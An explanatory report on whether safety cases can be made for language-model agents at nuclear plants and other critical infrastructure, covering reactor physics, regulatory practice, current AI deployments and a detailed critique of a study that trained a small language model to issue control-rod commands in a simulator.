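# Safety cases for language-model agents that control nuclear plants and other critical infrastructure

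## Reactor control, plant protection and the safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and other hazardous installations write safety cases, especially in Britain, and regulators assess them. So far, these cases have covered pumps, valves, conventional software and trained people. In a language-model control agent, by contrast, a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, chooses or proposes actions on physical equipment. Whether anyone could write a convincing safety case for such an agent at a nuclear plant depends partly on the model, but at least as much on how the reactor responds to commands and what equipment is available to shut it down.

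### How rods change reactor power

A power reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fragments heat the fuel, and two or three new neutrons fly off, some of which split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Power holds steady when k = 1. Control rods contain materials such as boron that absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers k and pulling them out raises it. If an operator pulls a rod out a little while power is steady, power climbs until something brings k back to 1, so the rod's position alone does not determine the power level.

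How fast power climbs depends on a small minority of the neutrons. Nearly all neutrons appear at the instant of fission, and in a water-cooled reactor each lasts for perhaps a ten-thousandth of a second. If these were the only neutrons, an excess of 0.001 in k would multiply power by e (about 2.7) every tenth of a second, or by about 22,000 in one second, and no motor could keep up. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge later, from fragments that decay over seconds to minutes. With these delayed neutrons included, the same excess makes power jump quickly by about 18% and then grow by a factor of e roughly every 70 seconds, which a person or an ordinary controller can manage. Once the excess passes about 0.0065, the reaction no longer depends on the delayed neutrons, and power grows on the fast timescale again. Designers therefore limit how much any rod can add to k, and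 how quickly.

Much of a reactor's stability comes from temperature feedback. As fuel heats up, its uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons. As cooling water heats up, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they split uranium well. In the usual water-cooled designs, both effects lower the multiplication factor k, so after a small rod withdrawal the core warms and settles at a somewhat higher power. (In the Chernobyl design, boiling strongly raised k.) Even when feedback lowers k, its strength varies with the age of the fuel and the amount of boron dissolved in the coolant, and one step of rod movement has more effect in some weeks than in others.

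Xenon makes the core's history matter as well. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays with a half-life of 6.6 hours into xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. At steady power, the core destroys xenon as fast as it forms. If operators cut power, the core immediately destroys xenon more slowly, while the iodine from earlier hours keeps decaying. Xenon therefore builds up for several hours and lowers k before it decays away. Two reactors can show the same power at noon and need opposite rod movements by three o'clock because they ran at different power levels that morning. A controller that receives only the current readings, whether it is a person or a language model, lacks part of the information it needs to choose the next move.

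### Control, protection and defence in depth

The control system works continuously to keep a plant at its desired operating state. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, one control loop compares the coolant temperature with the target for the turbine's load and moves the control rods in or out accordingly. Other loops regulate pressure and feedwater.

The protection system is separate equipment that shuts the plant down or starts safety functions when readings cross set limits. It may do nothing visible for months. A typical system has four groups of sensors. If any two groups read beyond a limit, breakers open and cut the current to the magnets holding the rods, which fall into the core within a few seconds. A power cut also makes the rods fall. The reactor is still hazardous after shutdown because decaying fission products give off heat, at first 6 or 7% of full power,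 or some 200 megawatts in a large reactor. The protection system therefore also starts the pumps that carry this heat away.

A language model on the control side still needs a substantial safety case, even if the separate protection system can cope with the control failures that safety analysts already assume. Analysts routinely calculate, for example, what follows if a fault drives a bank of rods outward at full speed. One reason is that the risk depends on how often the protection system has to act. Suppose that control faults place a demand on it once a year, and that its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it has to act, is 1 in 10,000. Unprotected faults then occur about once in 10,000 years. If the controller provokes a demand every week, they occur about once in 190 years with the same protection system. The calculation also assumes that whatever caused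 the demand left the protection system intact, and an agent that shares a sensor or a network with it may break that assumption. In addition, the analysts' list of faults came from experience of how motors, relays and conventional software fail. An agent that commands rods, boron and feedwater together could produce combinations that are not on the list.

Nuclear engineers call the wider arrangement defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection, each of which should hold if the one before it fails. The International Atomic Energy Agency distinguishes five levels. The first is sound design and steady operation, which prevent disturbances, and the second is control and monitoring systems, which catch those that occur anyway. The third is the protection and safety systems that deal with the accidents designers planned for. The fourth is extra equipment and procedures that limit the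 damage from worse accidents, and the fifth is off-site emergency response, which protects the public from a radioactive release. A control agent would work at the first two levels. A plant that installed one could rely on the third level to protect against the agent's failures only if it showed that those failures would not impair that level.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. ONR replaced two older guides with this one in June 2026, hoping to return safety cases to their original purpose as working documents that operators use (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

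ONR expects a safety case to provide a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. It gives the example claim that the fuel stays intact, as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The argument explains why the claim holds. It could be that the metal cladding around the fuel fails only if it overheats, that it cannot overheat while liquid water wets it, and that no anticipated fault raises power far enough to dry it out before the control rods fall. The evidence supports each step, and includes heat-transfer experiments, calculations, reports that check the computer codes against measurements, and records of how long the rods took to drop.

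The assumptions in a case of this kind also become operating rules. If the argument assumes that rods never withdraw faster than a certain speed, the plant must keep to that limit, and somebody has to maintain and test the device that enforces it. An agent that could request any speed would undermine this part of the case unless a hard limit downstream of the agent restricted the actual speed. Assurance engineers call a specific reason to doubt a claim, such as this one, a defeater, and whoever writes the case must either answer it or accept it openly. ONR likewise asks the operator for a balanced account that identifies areas of optimism, uncertainty and weakness.

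Accidents have shaped much of the long industrial history of safety cases. Britain set up its nuclear licensing regime after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the standard site licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform, where 167 people died in 1988, brought safety cases to the North Sea, and British railways adopted them in the 1990s. A safety case does not guarantee safety. The Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board, had a safety case that missed the key dangers. ONR devotes an appendix of its guide to that accident.

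Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that the failure is a general one. Safety cases drift towards the production of documents, he writes, and AI-generated text may speed the drift by yielding cases that read coherently while nobody involved grasps the system. His remedy is to make understanding itself something that people must justify: a written basis for thinking that the decision makers understand enough, together with personal statements that colleagues can challenge. (ONR, for its part, now wants operators to disclose any use of AI in preparing a safety case.)

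This standard is hard to apply to a language-model agent, because even its developers cannot fully explain why it produces one output and not another, but it may still be possible to meet. Bloomfield borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that understanding rests on accounts that are "true enough" for their purpose, and engineers routinely work with simplified models. A plant's engineers might understand an agent well enough to make a decision if they were sure what it could not do, even if they knew little about its inner workings. The safety case would then depend mostly on the limits around the language model.

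### A system in a place of use

AI developers have recently adopted the term "safety case". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward). It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out defence in depth over a model's life, with sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use it, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

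These documents concern a model and its developer's handling of it, including whether the model might escape its test environment or users might turn it to harm. The answers are useful to a plant, but they do not establish whether the cladding stays wet at a particular reactor. In the definition that Bloomfield cites, a safety case shows that a system is adequately dependable "for a given application in a given environment". The same model would pose different hazards in two control rooms with different instruments and rod characteristics. The hazard also depends on whether a plant's software discards a late reply or acts on it, and on whether three people are awake at four in the morning or a single tired one.

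ONR expects a safety case to reflect the actual site and to state its limits, including the period for which it holds. It also assigns ownership of the case to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety, which must have the technical ability to understand its suppliers' work. An operator that buys a model therefore remains responsible for safety, and if the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the operator must justify the change to the plant.

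As a partial exception, ONR assesses some reactor designs before it has granted any site a licence, and a vendor could arguably seek a similar assessment for an agent and its surrounding software. But such a generic case would rest on many assumptions about the host plant, and each plant would have to show that they hold.

### Four roles for a language model

What an AI system does matters as much as where it is used. Different uses within a nuclear plant carry very different hazards, so it helps to distinguish four of them.

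| Role | Example of the model's output | What happens before equipment moves |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | Earlier reports of a leaking seal on the same type of pump | A person reads, decides and acts |
| Advising operators | "The flow sensor on loop B has probably failed" | A person judges the diagnosis and chooses an action |
| Proposing commands | "Insert rod bank D by four steps" | A person or an independent check accepts that command |
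| Executing commands | The same command, sent to the rod drives | Nothing, unless separate equipment blocks it |

The roles are less distinct in practice than in a table. A search tool that returns the wrong procedure can lead to the wrong repair. If operators approve every proposal out of habit, an agent that only proposes actions comes close to executing them, whatever the procedure manual requires.

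Nearly all known use of these models at power reactors is for search. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in October 2026 that almost all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer that year to integrate AI into their operations, and that most had accepted; Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces the main passages. "Operations" here mostly means searching documents, not controlling the reactor. The most widely available product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, from the Californian company Atomic Canyon. It helps staff search very large collections of documents, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two parts, one that answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides and technical reports,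 and another that finds accounts of earlier events at other plants. The search model behind both was trained on more than 53 million pages of data from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Early users, including Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, tried the assistants for six months before the launch in August.

In *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, Austin (2026) listed a third part, a troubleshooting module that would help staff draw up plans for degraded components. This is closer to advising than to searching. Robert Austin works at EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, which manages the project. In his slides from March, he scheduled the module for the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. According to a note on the first slide, all the screenshots showed unverified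 output.

Other products follow the same pattern. In November 2024, Diablo Canyon in California installed an Atomic Canyon system that the company describes as the first generative AI on site at a US nuclear plant. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* reports that the system was meant to cut document searches from hours to seconds. Southern Nuclear's staff have used an assistant for operating experience since June 2025 and have another for safety procedures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*. The start-up Nuclearn, which counts more than 65 US partners, mostly helps plants search records and file paperwork. It has also begun a project with the simulator company GSE Solutions, covered in Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, to bring AI into the replica control rooms where operators train, but not into working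 control rooms.

Argonne National Laboratory in the United States provides the clearest example of a language model used for advising. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a design in which a program called PRO-AID, rather than the language model, makes the diagnosis. PRO-AID compares live readings with physics-based models of normal behaviour and, where they disagree, calculates the probability of each possible fault. A second program puts this reasoning into a fixed structure that restricts what the language model may write, and the model then explains the fault to operators and answers their questions. The engineers tried the system on a test loop for sodium-cooled reactor components, where it identified a faulty sensor. One sensor on a test loop is little evidence of reliability, but the design is instructive because an error by the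 language model would garble the explanation without changing the diagnosis.

Researchers have trained a language model to write control-rod commands for a simulated reactor, but nothing comparable has appeared in the announcements about working plants.

No language model is publicly known to execute commands at a power reactor as of early December 2026. IEEE Spectrum's article stated that the models behind NIVA and Nuclearn report to humans and are kept well away from plant operations. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, does not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article. These statements cover two suppliers in one country. For the rest of the world, the only evidence is the absence of reports. This is weaker evidence, although an operator would find it hard to put a language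 model in charge of reactor equipment without its regulator's knowledge.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences has announced a more ambitious plan. In July 2026 its Institute of Modern Physics presented "AI for ADANES", a road map for AI in the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System. The ADANES core stays subcritical, with k below 1, so the chain reaction dies away unless a particle accelerator keeps supplying neutrons. The institute's *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) describes an architecture with five layers. Two of them, physical-system control and intelligent-agent coordination, go well beyond document search, but the announcement does not specify whether a language model would do either job. So far the road map is little more than a statement of intent. CiADS, the facility where the institute means to test ADANES, is still under construction,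 and The Star's *‘1,000-year source’* (2026) gives 2027 as the year it goes online.

### Chemical plants, grids and water works

Much of this applies to other infrastructure. Chemical plants, electricity grids and water works all have control systems that run continuously and, to varying degrees, separate protection, such as relief valves and automatic shutdown systems at a chemical plant, relays that disconnect a faulty line on a grid, and interlocks that stop a dosing pump at a water works. The four roles apply to each of them, but the safe state differs considerably. A nuclear reactor has a fairly clear one, with the rods in and cooling running. A chemical reactor may have none that operators can reach quickly. Some chemical reactions speed up as they heat, the reverse of the feedback in most power reactors, and stopping the stirrer or the coolant at the wrong moment can start a runaway.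 On a grid, disconnection protects the equipment but cuts off customers, and because supply and demand must balance from second to second, the effects of one wrong switching command can spread across a region. Water works usually have hours of storage, but a wrong chemical dose may set off no alarm and reach households before anyone samples the water. A safety case for an agent there would therefore have to rely more on independent measurement of the water than on rapid shutdown.

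## How a language model was trained to command control rods

A group based at the University of Illinois has trained a small language model to write control-rod commands and has tested those commands in a reactor simulator. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, report that once the model had enough training examples, its largest errors disappeared. A safety case for a language-model control agent would lean heavily on a result like that, so it matters what the experiment measured. No real rods moved. (The learned controller that Idaho National Laboratory (2026) and two universities connected to a real research reactor used reinforcement learning and not a language model, and the reactor's own safety systems kept full control.)

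### From simulator runs to lines of text

The simulator, KOMODO, is an open-source program that calculates how neutrons spread through the core of a pressurised-water reactor and how the fuel and coolant respond. The simulated control rods move in two groups, called banks. A bank's position ranges from 0 to 180 steps, with 180 being fully withdrawn. Every run in the main experiment began with power at 1.0 (100% of its starting value), bank 1 at 180 and bank 2 at 100. A small movement near 100 steps changes power considerably, so bank 1, which starts at 180, has to move further than bank 2 for the same effect.

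Each command consists of six numbers: a target position, a start time and a speed in steps per second for each of the two banks. Each example is a line of eight numbers, with the initial power and target power followed by the command. The group ran commands in KOMODO to produce sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In each set, about 30% of the commands moved only bank 1, 30% moved only bank 2, 30% moved both banks starting together, and 10% moved both banks starting at different times. This mix matters because quite different commands can bring the reactor to the same power.

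### Two phases of training

The group started from SmolLM2-360M, a general-purpose language model with 360 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is very small by current standards. A language model reads text as tokens, short pieces such as a word or a digit, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to make the token that comes next in the training text more probable. The model writes a rod command the same way it finishes a sentence. The program supplies the two power values, and the model continues the line with six more numbers.

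In phase 1 the group removed the power values and trained the model on the six command numbers alone. The model could learn what a valid command looks like, such as the 0 to 180 range for positions and the speeds that tend to go with each movement, but not what a command does to a reactor.

Phase 2 restored the power values and trained the model to connect a requested power with a command. The group used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the existing parameters and learns a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the model's grids of parameters, the adapted version is

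W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and r, their shared dimension, is 32 here (α, a scaling factor, is 64). For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, ordinary retraining would adjust a million numbers, and the correction has only 64,000. The intention was to keep what phase 1 had taught while adding the link to power. Training on the largest set took six hours on one consumer graphics card.

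When the group skipped phase 1 and went straight to LoRA, only 0.3% of commands brought power within 5% of the target, and the mean error was 235%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two-phase order is a fundamental requirement. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that LoRA alone could not teach this model the format and the physics at once. Retraining all the parameters in a single phase might have worked, but their baselines did not include it.

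### One command and its score

In an example with invented numbers, an operator wants to cut power by 20%. The program gives the model the values 1.0 and −0.20, and the model continues with 180, 0, 1, 88, 5, 2. The first three numbers leave bank 1 where it is. Under the last three, bank 2 waits five seconds and then moves from step 100 to step 88 at two steps per second, so it stops eleven seconds into the run.

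KOMODO now works out the consequences. Power falls as the rods enter, until temperature feedback brings k back to 1. At a fixed time the simulator reports 0.812, and the error is

|0.812 − 0.80| / 0.80 = 1.5%

The command therefore succeeds at a tolerance of 2% or more and fails at 1%.

This is outcome-based scoring. Label-based scoring would compare the command with the one recorded in the data for that target. If the recorded command had moved bank 1 from 180 to 130 and left bank 2 alone, the model's answer would be scored as wrong by 50 steps on one bank and 12 on the other, even though the reactor ended up almost where the operator wanted it. In the study, the model's average error in bank 1's position on held-out examples that moved only that bank stayed at 26 or 27 steps however much data it had trained on, while success in the simulator rose from 36.9% to 97.4% over the same range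 of training data. Anyone assembling evidence for a plant should want outcome-based scoring, because equipment responds to the command it receives, whether or not that command resembles a recorded one.

Outcomes were scored only after training, though, and the scores were not used to update the model's parameters. Lee and colleagues describe success in the simulator as an implicit reward that shaped the model's behaviour, but in both phases the model learned to reproduce recorded digits, which is label-based learning. The simulator influenced training only by producing the examples, and it was used afterwards to test the model.

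The score also covers only the final power, so a command that sent power well above the target and brought it back in time would count as a success.

### More examples and fewer large errors

For each size of training set, the group ran 2,000 new commands through KOMODO. A severe excursion is a final power more than 10% from the target.

| Result in 2,000 runs | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
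|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1% of target | 6.0% | 26.2% | 92.0% |
| Within 5% of target | 36.9% | 83.9% | 97.4% |
| Severe excursions | 771 | 89 | 0 |
| Within 5%, for changes under 10% | 50.1% | 76.5% | 86% |
| Within 5%, for changes of 10–30% | 31.2% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Within 5%, for changes of 30–50% | 36.2% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Commands that moved only bank 2 | 78.1% | 71.3% | 76.1% |

Mean error fell consistently as the training set grew, from 10.05% with the smallest set to 0.61% with the largest. On this task, more data of the right kind removed the big misses, at least within 2,000 runs. None were observed, but the true rate could still be around 0.15%.

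At the largest scale, all 53 runs that missed the 5% band were small changes, since success elsewhere was 100%. Small changes were the hardest partly because the error is measured as a percentage of the target power, not of the change the operator requested. If the operator asks to go from 100% to 97% and power ends at 91%, the error is about 6%, and the reactor has moved three times as far as requested. The same definition can also be lenient. Starting from 100% power, leaving the rods alone would count as a success within 5% for any target between roughly 95% and 105%. If requests were evenly spread, doing nothing would pass about half of the small-change tests, which is also what the model trained on 1,000 examples scored. A plant near steady operation makes mostly small adjustments, so the 86% success rate on small changes may be a better guide to everyday use than the overall 97.4%.

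The 10% threshold has a similar weakness. The count of severe excursions measures accuracy on the task and is only a loose proxy for danger. Lee and colleagues call these excursions catastrophic errors that would trigger protective actions in a real reactor, but protection systems respond to absolute limits, such as a maximum power level, regardless of what the operator requested. A run that ends at 67% power after a request for 60% counts as a severe excursion but would be unlikely to trigger a protective action.

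Most of the remaining misses came from commands to move both banks at the same time. The largest-scale model gave such commands in 75 of the 2,000 runs, and only 23 of them ended within 5%. If every miss occurred on a small change, so did these 52 failures, and one bank is enough for a small change. This counts against the group's interpretation that the model reserves two-bank commands for the rare requests that one bank cannot meet. The fault is easy to recognise from outside, which is fairly welcome news for a safety engineer. A rule that refused simultaneous movements would have caught 52 of the 53 misses.

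### The preference for bank 2

Lee and colleagues also make a claim about how the model came to behave as it did. Only 30% of the training examples moved bank 2 alone, yet 76.1% of the commands did so after training on the largest set. (Their abstract puts 95% of commands on "a single-bank strategy", but that is roughly the total for bank 1 alone and bank 2 alone together, which comes to 96.1%.) They measure the gap between the two mixtures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

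D = Σ p · ln(p/q)

where p is the share of each type of movement in the model's commands and q its share in the training data. D is zero when the shares match. It came to 0.55 for the largest set, and the group takes this as evidence that the model had worked out which movements are reliable and was optimising for success instead of imitating.

The results for the smallest training set make that hard to accept. With 1,000 examples, the model moved bank 2 alone in 78.1% of runs, with D at 0.54, but failed nearly two-thirds of the time. It favored bank 2 before it could do the task reliably, so the preference can hardly be the result of learning what works. A high D doesn't rule out imitation either. If 40% of the training commands suited to some target use bank 2, and the rest are divided among other movements, a program that merely copies by always taking the most probable continuation will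 choose bank 2 every time.

A simpler physical explanation could be that bank 2 starts where rods have the most effect. To test this, the group trained a new model on 100,000 examples, half from the usual start and half from a mirrored start with bank 1 at 100 and bank 2 at 180, and added both banks' starting positions to each line of text. From the mirrored start, commands that moved only bank 1 rose from 18.4% to 41.4%, so the model does respond to where the rods are. But commands that moved only bank 2 still made up 47.1%, even though bank 2 was now fully withdrawn. The group describes a rule that targets the more effective bank, but this is true only as a tendency.

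This experiment matters more for safety than for the argument about imitation, because large errors reappeared. From the mirrored start, 90.3% of runs ended within 5% and 58.4% within 1%. The worst was 21.2% off, and 1.8% of the runs, about 36 in 2,000, were severe excursions. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the simulated core's geometry. Bank 1 controls six rod assemblies in the full core and bank 2 only four, so each step of bank 1 has more effect, which makes fine control harder. This explanation is reasonable, and real plants also have rods of unequal strength.

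Even at the usual start, the two-position model had about two severe excursions, where the original had none. Its success within 1% fell from 92.0% to 67.3%, while success within 5% rose from 97.4% to 99.6%. The rise probably has to do with simultaneous movements, which almost vanished (2 commands in 2,000). A developer who ranked the models by success within 5% would therefore choose the two-position model despite its severe excursions. Half of the training data came from the mirrored start, and nobody has shown how the model performs from a start outside that data, such as one with both banks at 140.

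### The baselines and a missing comparison

To show that the task was not trivial, the group compared the model with two conventional rules. The first multiplies the requested change in power by a fixed number to get a rod movement:

Δs = K · (target power − initial power)

The first rule uses one value of K, fitted to six simulator runs, and brought power within 5% of the target in 40.7% of tests. The second uses six values of K, one each for small, medium and large increases and decreases in power, and succeeded in 75.8% of tests. It succeeded in every test in four of the six categories, but in only 16.9% of tests for large decreases.

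Lee and colleagues attribute that last figure to saturation. They argue that deeply inserted rods lose their effect and that no proportional rule could recover it. But the language model met the same targets with the same rods, so the rods still had enough effect. The rule failed because it is linear and could not follow the rods' curved response. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both baselines are weak. They label them "PID", after the standard industrial controller, but explain that the rules have no integral or derivative part, and they accept that modern methods routinely do better. A comparison with model-predictive control, which repeatedly uses a model of the plant to solve for the best next move, is under way.

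The paper does not compare the model with a much simpler method, a lookup table. In the main test, the initial power is always 1.0 and the rods always start in the same places, so only the target power varies between requests. The task is to find a command that produces that power. Because KOMODO is deterministic, the same command always gives the same result. A table of simulator runs, sorted by the power each one reached, could therefore be used to answer a request by taking the nearest entry or interpolating between two.

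A rough estimate suggests that a table of 1,000 stored runs would do better than the language model trained on 1,000 examples. The targets span at most 100 percentage points, from a 50% cut to a 50% increase. If the stored runs were spread evenly over that range, neighbours would lie 0.1 points apart, and the nearest would nearly always be well within 1% of the target. The model came that close in 6.0% of tests. The stored runs may be less evenly spread than this, and the estimate assumes that the target in each record is the power the simulator reached. Still, the table would have to be very patchy to do worse than the model. The test runs are also less independent of the training data than they sound, because with 100,000 training examples along one line, almost every "new" target has a training target right beside it.

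A table becomes impractical when the answer depends on starting power, the positions of several rod banks, the age of the fuel, and boron and xenon levels, because each variable multiplies the number of entries. A learned model might work better in such cases. But the main experiment holds all of these variables fixed, so it cannot show whether the language model has that advantage.

### Figures that conflict

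Several of the study's numbers contradict each other, most seriously those for the worst case. Lee and colleagues write that with 100,000 examples the worst error fell to under 2%. But they also report 1,947 successes within 5%, which leaves 53 runs with larger errors, and a 99th-percentile error of 7.22%, so about 20 runs were at least that far off. An engineer who set a margin from the 2% figure would underestimate the worst error by a factor of more than three.

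The same numbers bear on the claim that the variance of the errors, a measure of their spread, fell about 500-fold. The group gets this by dividing 250 for the smallest training set by 0.5 for the largest. The second value is too low. To make the variance as small as the other results allow, put 20 runs at exactly 7.22%, the other 33 misses at exactly 5%, and give the remaining 1,947 runs an identical error of 0.47%, which yields the reported mean of 0.61%. The variance is then

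(20 × 7.22² + 33 × 5² + 1,947 × 0.47²) / 2,000 − 0.61² ≈ 0.77

and 250 divided by 0.77 is about 320. Real errors would be more spread out than in this tidy arrangement, so the reduction was at most some 320-fold if 250 is correct. That is still a big improvement, though much of its size comes from how badly the smallest model performed. Lee and colleagues repeat the 500-fold figure in a reworded abstract that also presents the work as, to their knowledge, the first demonstration of its kind.

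Other discrepancies are smaller. The group describes single-bank commands at the largest scale as perfectly reliable in one place, but elsewhere gives success rates of 99.5% for bank 2 and about 97% for bank 1. Those rates would add roughly 20 misses to the 52 from simultaneous movements, for a total above 70 instead of the reported 53. At the middle scale, if 96.0% of runs were within 10%, there would be 80 severe excursions, but the reported count is 89. In one passage, the group calls the jump from 26.2% to 92.0% a phase transition with a scaling exponent of 1.24. In another, it calls the curve smooth and calculates the exponent as 0.55, which is the value the formula gives.

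The main trend appears in every version of the figures despite these slips. But the slips would matter in a safety case, where an assessor must be able to trace a claim about the worst error to the run that produced it. The group has released its code, including the scripts that generate the data and run the tests, so an outsider could resolve most of the slips by repeating the 2,000 runs.

### A second simulator and a variable time window

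The group repeated the exercise with PyRK, a simpler simulator that treats the core as a single point and ignores differences from place to place. It solves the standard equation

dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) · n + Σ λᵢCᵢ

in which n is the neutron population, ρ the reactivity (how far k is from 1, as a fraction of k), β the delayed share of the neutrons and Λ the time between generations of prompt ones. The sum adds the neutrons that come from six groups of decaying fragments. A command here has only two numbers, the change in reactivity and the number of seconds over which to apply it, and all the changes were reductions. After training on 10,000 examples, more than 94% of 2,000 test runs ended within 1% of the target.

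Lee and colleagues ran both training phases again on PyRK data, so what they present as transfer from one simulator to another is transfer of the training method. The result does not show that a model trained in one simulator can operate in another, which is much closer to what a plant would need. PyRK is also an easier test, because the model has only two numbers to choose and no rod banks to coordinate.

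In another variant, the simulator read the final power at a time that varied between 60 and 100 seconds, and the program fed this time to the model through a small added network. When the group froze the language model and trained only the added network, just 48% of outputs were readable as commands. Training both together raised this to 100%, with 83.4% of runs within 5% and 22.4% within 1%. The group attributed the loss of precision to the harder task. But this variant was trained on 10,000 examples, and the original model, trained on the same number, scored 83.9% and 26.2%. Most of the gap to the best model therefore seems to come from having less training data, and the variable time seems to have reduced precision only slightly.

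### One command without feedback

The study uses "closed-loop" to mean that a simulator carries out the command and someone checks the result, whereas control engineers use it for a controller that measures the plant, acts, and measures again. KOMODO accepts one command, runs the whole manoeuvre and returns a final power. If a rod bank stuck halfway, the model would receive no sign of it and could not respond.

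Feedback might well improve the results. An ordinary control loop that is 6% off target corrects itself over the next few seconds or minutes, so the 53 single-shot misses are less alarming than they would be if each were final. But the main model cannot simply be run again to correct a miss. Once it has moved bank 2 to step 88 and cut power to 81%, the plant is in a state that appears nowhere in the training data, where every example began at a power of 1.0 with the banks at steps 180 and 100. The eight-number format also has no field for the new rod positions. Each further command would start from where the last one ended, so small errors could move the plant further from the training data or be corrected, and a test of isolated commands cannot show which would happen.

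The authors draw the boundary themselves, and more carefully than some of their wording elsewhere suggests. They separate three things:

- performance on the task, meaning that a single command from a fixed start reaches the target power;
- robustness within the sampled distribution, meaning that errors stay small across requests like those in the training data;
- safety for deployment, a property of the whole system that requires formal verification, fault tolerance, estimates of uncertainty, handling of abnormal conditions, fallback logic, and integration with operators and defence in depth.

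They claim the first two and say that their results do not support the third on their own. The second claim also needs qualifying, because it holds for the fixed start, where errors above 10% vanished, but not for the mirrored start, which was also part of the later model's training data.

Lee and colleagues see decision support as the most defensible near-term use. An operator would request several candidate commands, try them in a detailed simulator and approve one. The model provides no confidence estimate, so the operator would need the simulation to tell a routine proposal from a guess. Simulating each proposal first would have exposed all 53 misses in the main test, if the simulator matched the plant.

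### The follow-up

In November 2026 much the same group published a successor, *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026). They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to operate three systems: a reactor simulated in PyRK, a simulated steam turbine, and a real tabletop generator. For the reactor, they requested 4,500 final powers between 20 and 240 megawatts, starting from 250. The model came within 5% of the target in 98.6% of cases and within 1% in 72.5%. The earlier model, about a twentieth of the size, came within 1% in more than 94% of cases in the same simulator. However, the two tests may have differed in how many targets were at low power, where the same error in megawatts is a larger percentage. This time the group also checked temperatures during each run, and none crossed the limits they had set for fuel and coolant. For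 the reactor, the model still issued only one command per request.

Only the generator test gave the model repeated feedback. In the generator, a pump drives water through a tiny turbine to produce up to about 14 milliwatts. The model read the sensors and wrote a new pump setting roughly every seven seconds, for 455 requests over 53.6 minutes. The average error fell from 0.62 milliwatts on the first request after each change of target to 0.35 on the fifth. With a second language model of 8 billion parameters, it fell from 0.47 to 0.13. So a language model can use new measurements to correct itself on a rig where mistakes are harmless. With the first model, though, a quarter of the readings were more than 20% away from the target.

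The newer model also writes a physical explanation before each command for an operator to review. For the reactor, the final fuel temperature it predicted differed from the simulated one by only 0.39 °C on average, which gives the operator something to check. But the explanation ended with the same assessment in all 4,500 responses, copied from the training data, so it could not help anyone tell a good command from a bad one. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the explanations reflect how the model arrives at its commands. Their results cover only normal operation, in simulators of the same kind as those that produced the training data, and they leave faults, emergencies and long-term reliability to further work.

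## Domain training and perception-based control compared on rare large errors

Lee and colleagues present their rod-command model as an alternative to perception-based controllers, which infer a plant's state from images, video or screens before they act. They cite two findings: their own model's largest errors disappeared as its training set grew, and vision-language models (language models that also accept images or video) scored only 50 to 53% on quantitative physics tasks. Their model's training was domain-grounded, meaning that it covered the physics and commands of the plant type and that outputs were judged by their simulated physical result. The findings don't establish that such training lowers tail risk (the probability and size of rare large errors, as distinct from the average error) relative to perception-based control, because the study never tested a perception-based controller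 on the reactor task. All its baselines received the power values as numbers.

### Why measured values should help

A pressure transmitter has a stated range, a calibration record and an error that technicians can bound, often at a fraction of a percent. To read a dial from a camera image, software has to find the dial, locate the needle, match it to the scale and multiply by any factor printed on the faceplate. A mistake in any of these steps can cause a large error. For example, if the software misses a "×10" on the faceplate, its reading is wrong by a factor of ten.

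Training on physical results should help for a different reason. A model that learns to give plausible answers may produce a command that looks ordinary but fails badly. A penalty based on the resulting power would be largest for those commands. This half of the argument is still untested, because Lee and colleagues' model was never trained with such a penalty.

Measured and inferred values also differ less than the terms suggest. For example, engineers infer a reactor's power from the few neutrons that leak out of the core and reach detectors outside it, and they regularly rescale the result against the heat that the plant carries away. The advantage of this method is that there are decades of records of its errors.

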